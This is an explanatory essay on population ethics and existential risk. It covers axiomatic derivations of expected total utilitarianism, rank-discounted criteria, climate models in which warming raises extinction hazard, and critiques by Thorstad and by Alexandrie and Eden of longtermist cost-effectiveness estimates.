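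The second derivation assumes neutrality towards risk in population size. It also assumes that people who are certain to exist at a fixed level of wellbeing in both prospects never affect how the prospects are ranked. The third assumes that a prospect for a fixed population is better if it is better for each member, and that the critical level does not depend on who else exists.

The 2016 criterion satisfies the no-levelling-down axiom, because moving probability towards better lives raises well-being along the line. It does not assume expected value, as Asheim and Zuber themselves say. At this stage, a defender of the criterion could reply that Spears and Zuber had assumed the point in dispute.

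### Deriving expected value from dominance

Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, remove that assumption. They reach the same rule from six axioms, in a setting with a finite number of equally likely outcomes:

1. Society can compare any two populations when there is no risk.
2. Only levels of well-being matter, not who has them.
3. Small changes in well-being do not cause jumps in the ranking of a fixed population.
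4. There is some level *c* such that, if everyone lives at *c*, adding another person at *c* is neutral.
5. If one prospect is at least as good as another in every outcome and better in one, it is better overall. This is social statewise dominance.
6. If a prospect improves the chances of people who are certain to exist and leaves everyone else unaffected, it is better. Rearranging the levels of all the people who are certain to exist between equally likely outcomes, in the same way for each of them, makes no difference.

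The last axiom does not require comparing existence with non-existence. In one example with two equally likely outcomes, Ann has a wellbeing of 1 in the first outcome and does not exist in the second, whichever option society chooses. Bob exists in both outcomes. The first option gives him 1 in the first outcome and 7 in the second, while the second option gives him 9 and 1. Under the axiom, the second option is better because Bob's prospects are better and Ann is unaffected. Under expected average utilitarianism, the first option is better because its expected average wellbeing is 4, compared with 3 for the second.

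The proof first shows that the ranking of two options for a group cannot depend on which unaffected people also exist. If it did, one could put different unaffected people in two equally likely outcomes and construct two prospects, one of which would be better by statewise dominance even though the two would be equally good by the sixth axiom. This implies that society must add up values within each outcome and use a fixed critical level.

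The next step extends addition across outcomes. Suppose that Ann lives at 8 if a coin lands heads, Bob lives at 6 if it lands tails, and the critical level *c* is 2. Adding Bob at 2 in the heads outcome doesn't change the value, but makes him certain to exist. Under the sixth axiom, we can then swap his levels, giving him 6 with heads and 2 with tails. All the value is now in the heads outcome, where society must add Ann's and Bob's contributions. The same procedure works for any number of people and outcomes, so the axioms imply both summing well-being across people and taking its probability-weighted average across outcomes.

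If we enter each person in each outcome as a separate possible person, the 2016 criterion satisfies every axiom except statewise dominance. It violates that axiom in the coin example with 4,000 and 100 people. Adding a person at level 5 changes nothing if the coin lands heads and improves the outcome if it lands tails, yet the criterion ranks the addition as worse before the toss. This is a serious drawback because the planner would reject a policy that he or she knows could improve the outcome and could not make it worse.

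Applying rank discounting within each outcome and then averaging satisfies statewise dominance but can violate the sixth axiom. An earlier draft, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, lists this version among the rules that favour the wrong option for Bob. With β at 0.5, for instance, the first option scores 4.25 and the second 3.25 before averaging. Keeping rank discounting under risk therefore means giving up one of the two kinds of dominance.

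The additive rule also has a drawback for egalitarians, since it treats a prospect in which two people always have equal well-being as no better than one in which their well-being always differs, if each person faces the same chances in both. The axioms together require this, though none does alone. Gustafsson and his co-authors accept that readers may take the theorem either as an argument for the rule or as a warning about it, so these papers do not show that Zuber has abandoned rank discounting.

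In a later paper, *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) question the first axiom by allowing some populations of different sizes to be incomparable. Their first result allows a range of critical levels, and one prospect is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 5 and future people would have a welfare level of 3, preventing extinction is neither better nor worse than allowing it, other things equal. They then add a principle called negative dominance, which says that one prospect cannot be better than another unless at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as one of the other's. This principle reduces the range to a single level, which restores the additive rule.

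Others have kept looking for weaker assumptions. *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) treats lifetime well-being as the sum of momentary well-being and derives classical utilitarianism from weak axioms of anonymity and dominance.

### Tiny probabilities of vast futures

Under the additive rule, raising the probability of survival by Δp is worth Δp × *N* × (g(*u*) − g(*c*)) if *N* future people would all live at level *u*. Greaves and MacAskill take this step when they convert a reduction in extinction risk into lives. The theorem supports the multiplication but does not determine *c*, so it does not settle whether those lives count as a gain.

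Under the rule, no positive probability is too small to matter. The rule ranks a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of 10²⁴ extra lives above a certainty of 100 million equally good extra lives, because the expected number of extra lives in the gamble is a billion. For any certain benefit and any positive probability, some number of good lives makes the gamble better. Capping how good a single life can be does not prevent this, because the number of lives has no limit. A society that followed the rule might neglect large, certain benefits for outcomes that will almost surely never happen.

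Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject one of the axioms. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold conflicts with statewise dominance, because an improvement confined to a very unlikely outcome would then have no value. Capping the value of each outcome, as an aversion to catastrophe can do, conflicts with the sixth axiom. Suppose humanity has an even chance of dying out soon or of having a vast future, and Bob, who is alive today, will have a good life in one case and a mediocre life in the other. Under the sixth axiom, it doesn't matter in which case he has the good life. With a cap, it is better that he has the good life if humanity dies out soon, because the value of the vast future is already close to the cap.

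This disagreement is central. Bob's chances are the same either way and nobody else's life changes, so it is hard to say for whose sake society should care. But anyone who thinks Bob's good life matters more in a world with little good in it will reject the axiom, and with it the unlimited value of large numbers.

Even with its cap, the 2016 criterion can give great weight to a remote chance of a huge population. When everyone lives at the same level above *c*, it ranks prospects by expected population alone, as total utilitarianism does. A 1 in 10²⁰ chance of a future with 10²⁴ people is then as good as 10,000 people for certain. With δ at 0.001, that remote chance provides almost all the value that any future could have. Making that future certain would add less than 0.05, which is less than the value of one life.

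## What do the criteria recommend when climate policy can change the risk of extinction?

Zuber studied this question with Fleurbaey, Méjean and Pottier, but they did not use rank discounting. *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2017) ranks climate policies with a family of criteria that ranges from average to total utilitarianism, so its results don't show what Asheim and Zuber's criteria would recommend.

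A policy's score is the sum of a value for each date at which humanity might go extinct, weighted by the probability of that date. That value is the average value of everyone's consumption up to the date, measured from a fixed threshold, multiplied by the number of people raised to the power κ. If the population weight κ is 0, population size doesn't matter and the criterion is average utilitarianism. If κ is 1, the criterion is total utilitarianism, and adding a person whose consumption is at the threshold doesn't change the score. If κ is 0.5, a population a hundred times larger with the same average counts ten times as much.

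Inequality aversion, η, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra euro is worth half as much to the richer person when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2. The criteria include no pure time preference, so they discount later generations only because those generations may be richer or may never exist.

The trade-off between consumption and survival depends on what Méjean and her co-authors call the social value of catastrophic risk reduction, which is the amount of consumption a generation should be willing to give up for each unit reduction in the probability of extinction. It equals the expected value of humanity's continued existence divided by the value of extra consumption now.

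For example, suppose that κ is 1, population and consumption stay constant, and the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity can then expect to last about 1,000 more years. Cutting this year's risk to 0.09 per cent adds about a tenth of a year to that expectation. If everyone consumes ten times the threshold, that gain is worth about 21 per cent of one year's consumption when η is 1 and 47 per cent when η is 2.

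### Three emission paths

The 2017 paper compares business as usual with two policies that limit warming to 3 °C and 2 °C, using a climate-economy model called RESPONSE to calculate consumption and temperature on each path. Méjean and her co-authors take their baseline extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent a year from the Stern Review, and acknowledge that it has little or no empirical basis. Each degree of warming above 1 °C adds to this hazard. They vary the added hazard from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻² a year because there are no data to estimate it from. If warming stays at 2 °C for a century, humanity's chance of surviving that century is 82 per cent with an added hazard of 10⁻³ and 33 per cent with 10⁻².

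The first comparison leaves out economic damage from warming, so climate policy's only effects are to lower consumption and improve the chance of survival. Under total utilitarianism with η at 2, business as usual then ranks above the 3 °C path only if warming adds no extinction hazard. The 3 °C path ranks higher at every positive added hazard tested, even 10⁻⁷. Once economic damage is included, it ranks higher even without an added hazard.

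When the 2 °C path is also an option, the population weight matters more. The table shows the smallest added hazard, among those tested, that makes that path rank first, with damages included and η at 2.5.

| Population weight κ | Added hazard per degree, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 (average utilitarianism) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 (total utilitarianism) | 10⁻⁷ |

When η is 1.5, an added hazard of 10⁻⁵ is enough for average utilitarianism to recommend 2 °C over business as usual. When η is 3 or more and the added hazard is 10⁻⁶ or less, it recommends business as usual.

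Such small hazards can decide the ranking because they last. Suppose that one path leaves the world permanently 2 °C warmer than another, and that each degree adds 10⁻⁷ to the annual hazard. The extra risk of extinction over a century is only about 1 in 50,000, but the added hazard continues in every later century. With a baseline hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, it shortens humanity's expected future by about 0.2 years, which is two billion years of life for a population of ten billion. If later generations removed the extra hazard after a century, the loss would be about a tenth as large.

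In the model, lowering the temperature is the only way to reduce the risk of extinction, because that risk does not depend on wealth or adaptation. Méjean and her co-authors run the model for at least 10,000 years, since a shorter horizon can leave out so much of the benefit of survival that business as usual looks best.

### Why inequality aversion can push either way

In most climate models, people in the future are richer, so greater inequality aversion is a reason for the present generation to sacrifice less. When policy can change the risk of extinction, inequality aversion also affects the value of survival. An invented example under total utilitarianism combines the two effects. The threshold is 1, people today consume 10 and people in the future will consume 500. The table shows how many people today should each give up 5 per cent of their consumption to add one expected future person.

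| η | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 1 | 121 |
| 1.5 | 116 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 3 | 926 |

At first, raising η mainly reduces the value of the future person's wealth, so the number falls. Beyond about 1.5, that value falls little further, because most of it comes from being above the threshold at all. The sacrifice keeps losing value, because people who consume ten times the threshold also count as rich, so the number rises again.

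The climate model shows a similar pattern. With κ at 0.1 and an added hazard of 10⁻⁶, the 2 °C path is best when η is 1 or less, the 3 °C path is best when η is between 1.5 and 2.5, and the 2 °C path is best again when η is 3 or more.

In *When opposites attract*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2019) replace the three paths with 250 carbon budgets, which are limits on total emissions between 2015 and 2250. The budgets range from 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, consistent with 1.5 °C of warming, to 5,800 billion tonnes, which would cause more than 6 °C. With η at 2.5 and κ at 0.5, the best budget is 4,600 billion tonnes if warming adds no hazard and 2,800 billion if it adds 10⁻⁷ per degree. At that hazard, a century at 10 °C of warming would lower the chance of survival only from 90.479 to 90.471 per cent.

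In this draft, very low and very high inequality aversion both favour tight budgets, provided κ is above zero. With low aversion, the wealth of future people counts for a lot, so protecting their consumption and their existence is valuable. With high aversion, early extinction is especially bad because only the earlier, poorer generations will have lived. Under average utilitarianism with a very small added hazard, more inequality aversion means a looser budget, which is the usual result.

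If the added hazard is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the tightest budget is best for every combination of κ and η tested. But at 10⁻¹ the best budget becomes looser again, because extinction is so likely that it makes more sense to consume now. The draft calls this a doom effect.

The final version, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (*Ecological Economics*, 2023), models the catastrophe as a sharp fall in population and consumption instead of extinction. Low and high inequality aversion still lead to similar recommendations, but the reason for the high-aversion result is now simpler. A higher η gives less weight to ordinary damages, which fall on rich people, and more weight to the catastrophe, which makes people poor. This finding is closer to an argument for protecting badly off future people than for ensuring that future people exist.

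### What the agreement rests on

These results resemble Greaves and MacAskill's claim that the case for longtermism holds across theories of population ethics. The 2017 paper goes further in that even average utilitarians would pay to prevent extinction, whereas Greaves and MacAskill rely on catastrophes that leave a large population alive.

But average utilitarians do so only because the model makes later generations richer. If one generation has a welfare level of 1 and survival adds another at 3, the average rises to 2. If the later generation would also be at 1, the average stays the same, so average utilitarians would have society pay nothing for survival. Average and total utilitarians would therefore disagree about a future without growth, where total utilitarians would still want humanity to survive as long as people were above the threshold. The family of criteria also leaves out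 person-affecting views.

A permanent hazard of 0.1 per cent a year also means that humanity can expect only about 1,000 more years, or roughly 10¹¹ lives at ten billion per century. That is a thousandth of Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. On their cost figures, $100 spent on health systems against pandemics would then save 0.00002 lives, far fewer than the 0.025 saved by spending it on bednets. Spending $100 on AI safety would save 0.1 lives, still more than bednets.

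Ord's case assumes that the hazard can fall. He thinks humanity could bring existential risk down to a low level after this century and keep it there. If the hazard after this century is one in a million a year, humanity can expect another million years if it survives that long, so raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point adds 10,000 expected years. If the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year, the same increase adds only ten.

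The climate results hold without Ord's assumption, since an expected future of 1,000 years is enough to justify the 2 °C path for many values of κ and η. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism. They add that the longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation and is therefore unsuitable as a guide for democratic governments. A constant hazard makes the far future much smaller than in the longtermists' main estimates, but the far future still matters, because about 90 per cent of the 1,000 expected years lie more than a century away.

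### Thorstad on cumulative risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists often overlook this difference. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers a future of 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years and reasons that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

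Thorstad replies that this reduction must apply to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk of no more than about two in a million per century. People today can lower the risk in their own century, but they have much less control over the risk in the next ten million centuries.

Removing one risk is also less valuable when others remain, because people saved from a pandemic may die in a later catastrophe. Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who consider spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 per cent. Under their most favourable model, this costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century and the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. Thorstad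 puts the cost of the best global health programmes at about $100.

A high estimate of total risk therefore weakens the argument for reducing it, unless the risk will later fall. The objection about control applies only partly to climate policy, because emissions today can affect temperatures for many centuries, but the objection about other risks still applies. In the example with a 2 °C difference, the cooler path adds 0.2 years to humanity's expected future when the baseline hazard is 0.1 per cent, but about 20 years when it is 0.01 per cent.

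*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, disputes the assumption that the annual risk of extinction is constant. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which the reply argues is much too pessimistic. Asteroids will threaten humanity for as long as it exists, but the danger from advanced AI may largely pass if people survive its arrival. The reply also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the Stern Review's figure is at least ten times too high. The reply suggests a 5 or 10 per cent probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though this is only a subjective judgement.

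Even a small probability that the hazard will fall greatly lengthens humanity's expected future. If there is a 95 per cent chance that the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent and a 5 per cent chance that humanity lasts a million years, the expected future is about 51,000 years, and nearly all of that comes from the less likely case. Thorstad's calculations are therefore strongest against someone who is almost certain that the hazard will never fall. He doubts that it will fall, partly because each generation would have to keep the risk low largely for the benefit of later ones.

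### Population after a catastrophe

Thorstad also objects that longtermists estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support rather than how many are likely to be born. He cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 30 billion, Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety give about 0.03 lives per $100, about the same as bednets. Some critics expect high-fertility groups to grow or technology to make raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too, and that earlier labour-saving inventions did not stop the decline. The climate model cannot help settle this because the size of each generation is an input.

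Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask whether preventing extinction is the best use of money, even assuming that the future will be vast and that the value of good lives adds up, as under total utilitarianism. Parfit had argued that a catastrophe that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99 per cent, because only the first prevents all later generations. His argument assumes that the survivors' descendants would eventually rebuild the population.

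Alexandrie and Eden compare risks by dividing the share of all present and future lives that would be lost in a catastrophe by the share of present lives that would be lost. They assume that governments have already spread their spending so that the last dollar on each risk saves the same number of present lives. A donor who cares about all generations should then prioritise reducing the risks with the highest ratio. The ratio is 1 for extinction and can be close to zero for a catastrophe from which the population fully recovers.

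Whether the population recovers depends on how people decide to have children:

- If social norms determine family size, a catastrophe that kills half the population leaves it permanently half as large as it would have been, so the ratio is 1.
- If natural resources limit the population, survivors have more resources each and the population recovers. But a permanent increase in resources would then also raise the population permanently.
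- In the Barro–Becker model, in which parents weigh children against consumption, a labour shortage raises wages and makes time spent on children more costly. The population may then fall further.

Their most general example holds under either the first or the third model. If a nuclear war destroys half the population and half the capital, each survivor has as much capital as before, so wages and fertility stay the same and the population remains half as large as it would have been. Preventing such a war is then as valuable per dollar as preventing extinction.

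The published version is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). According to the online summary *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the chapter also estimates the effect of saving lives with bednets and giving the people saved enough capital to keep capital per worker constant. This costs about $45,000 per life. If the resulting population increase lasts throughout a future with 10²⁴ people, $100 adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, though less than their figure for AI. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally, because it depends on fertility behaviour staying the same indefinitely.

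The summary also includes an objection to treating spending on each catastrophe separately. Money spent on pandemic preparedness reduces the risk of mild outbreaks, severe outbreaks and extinction, so the ratio for any real programme is an average over many outcomes. This makes it harder to show whether preventing smaller catastrophes is better or worse than preventing extinction.
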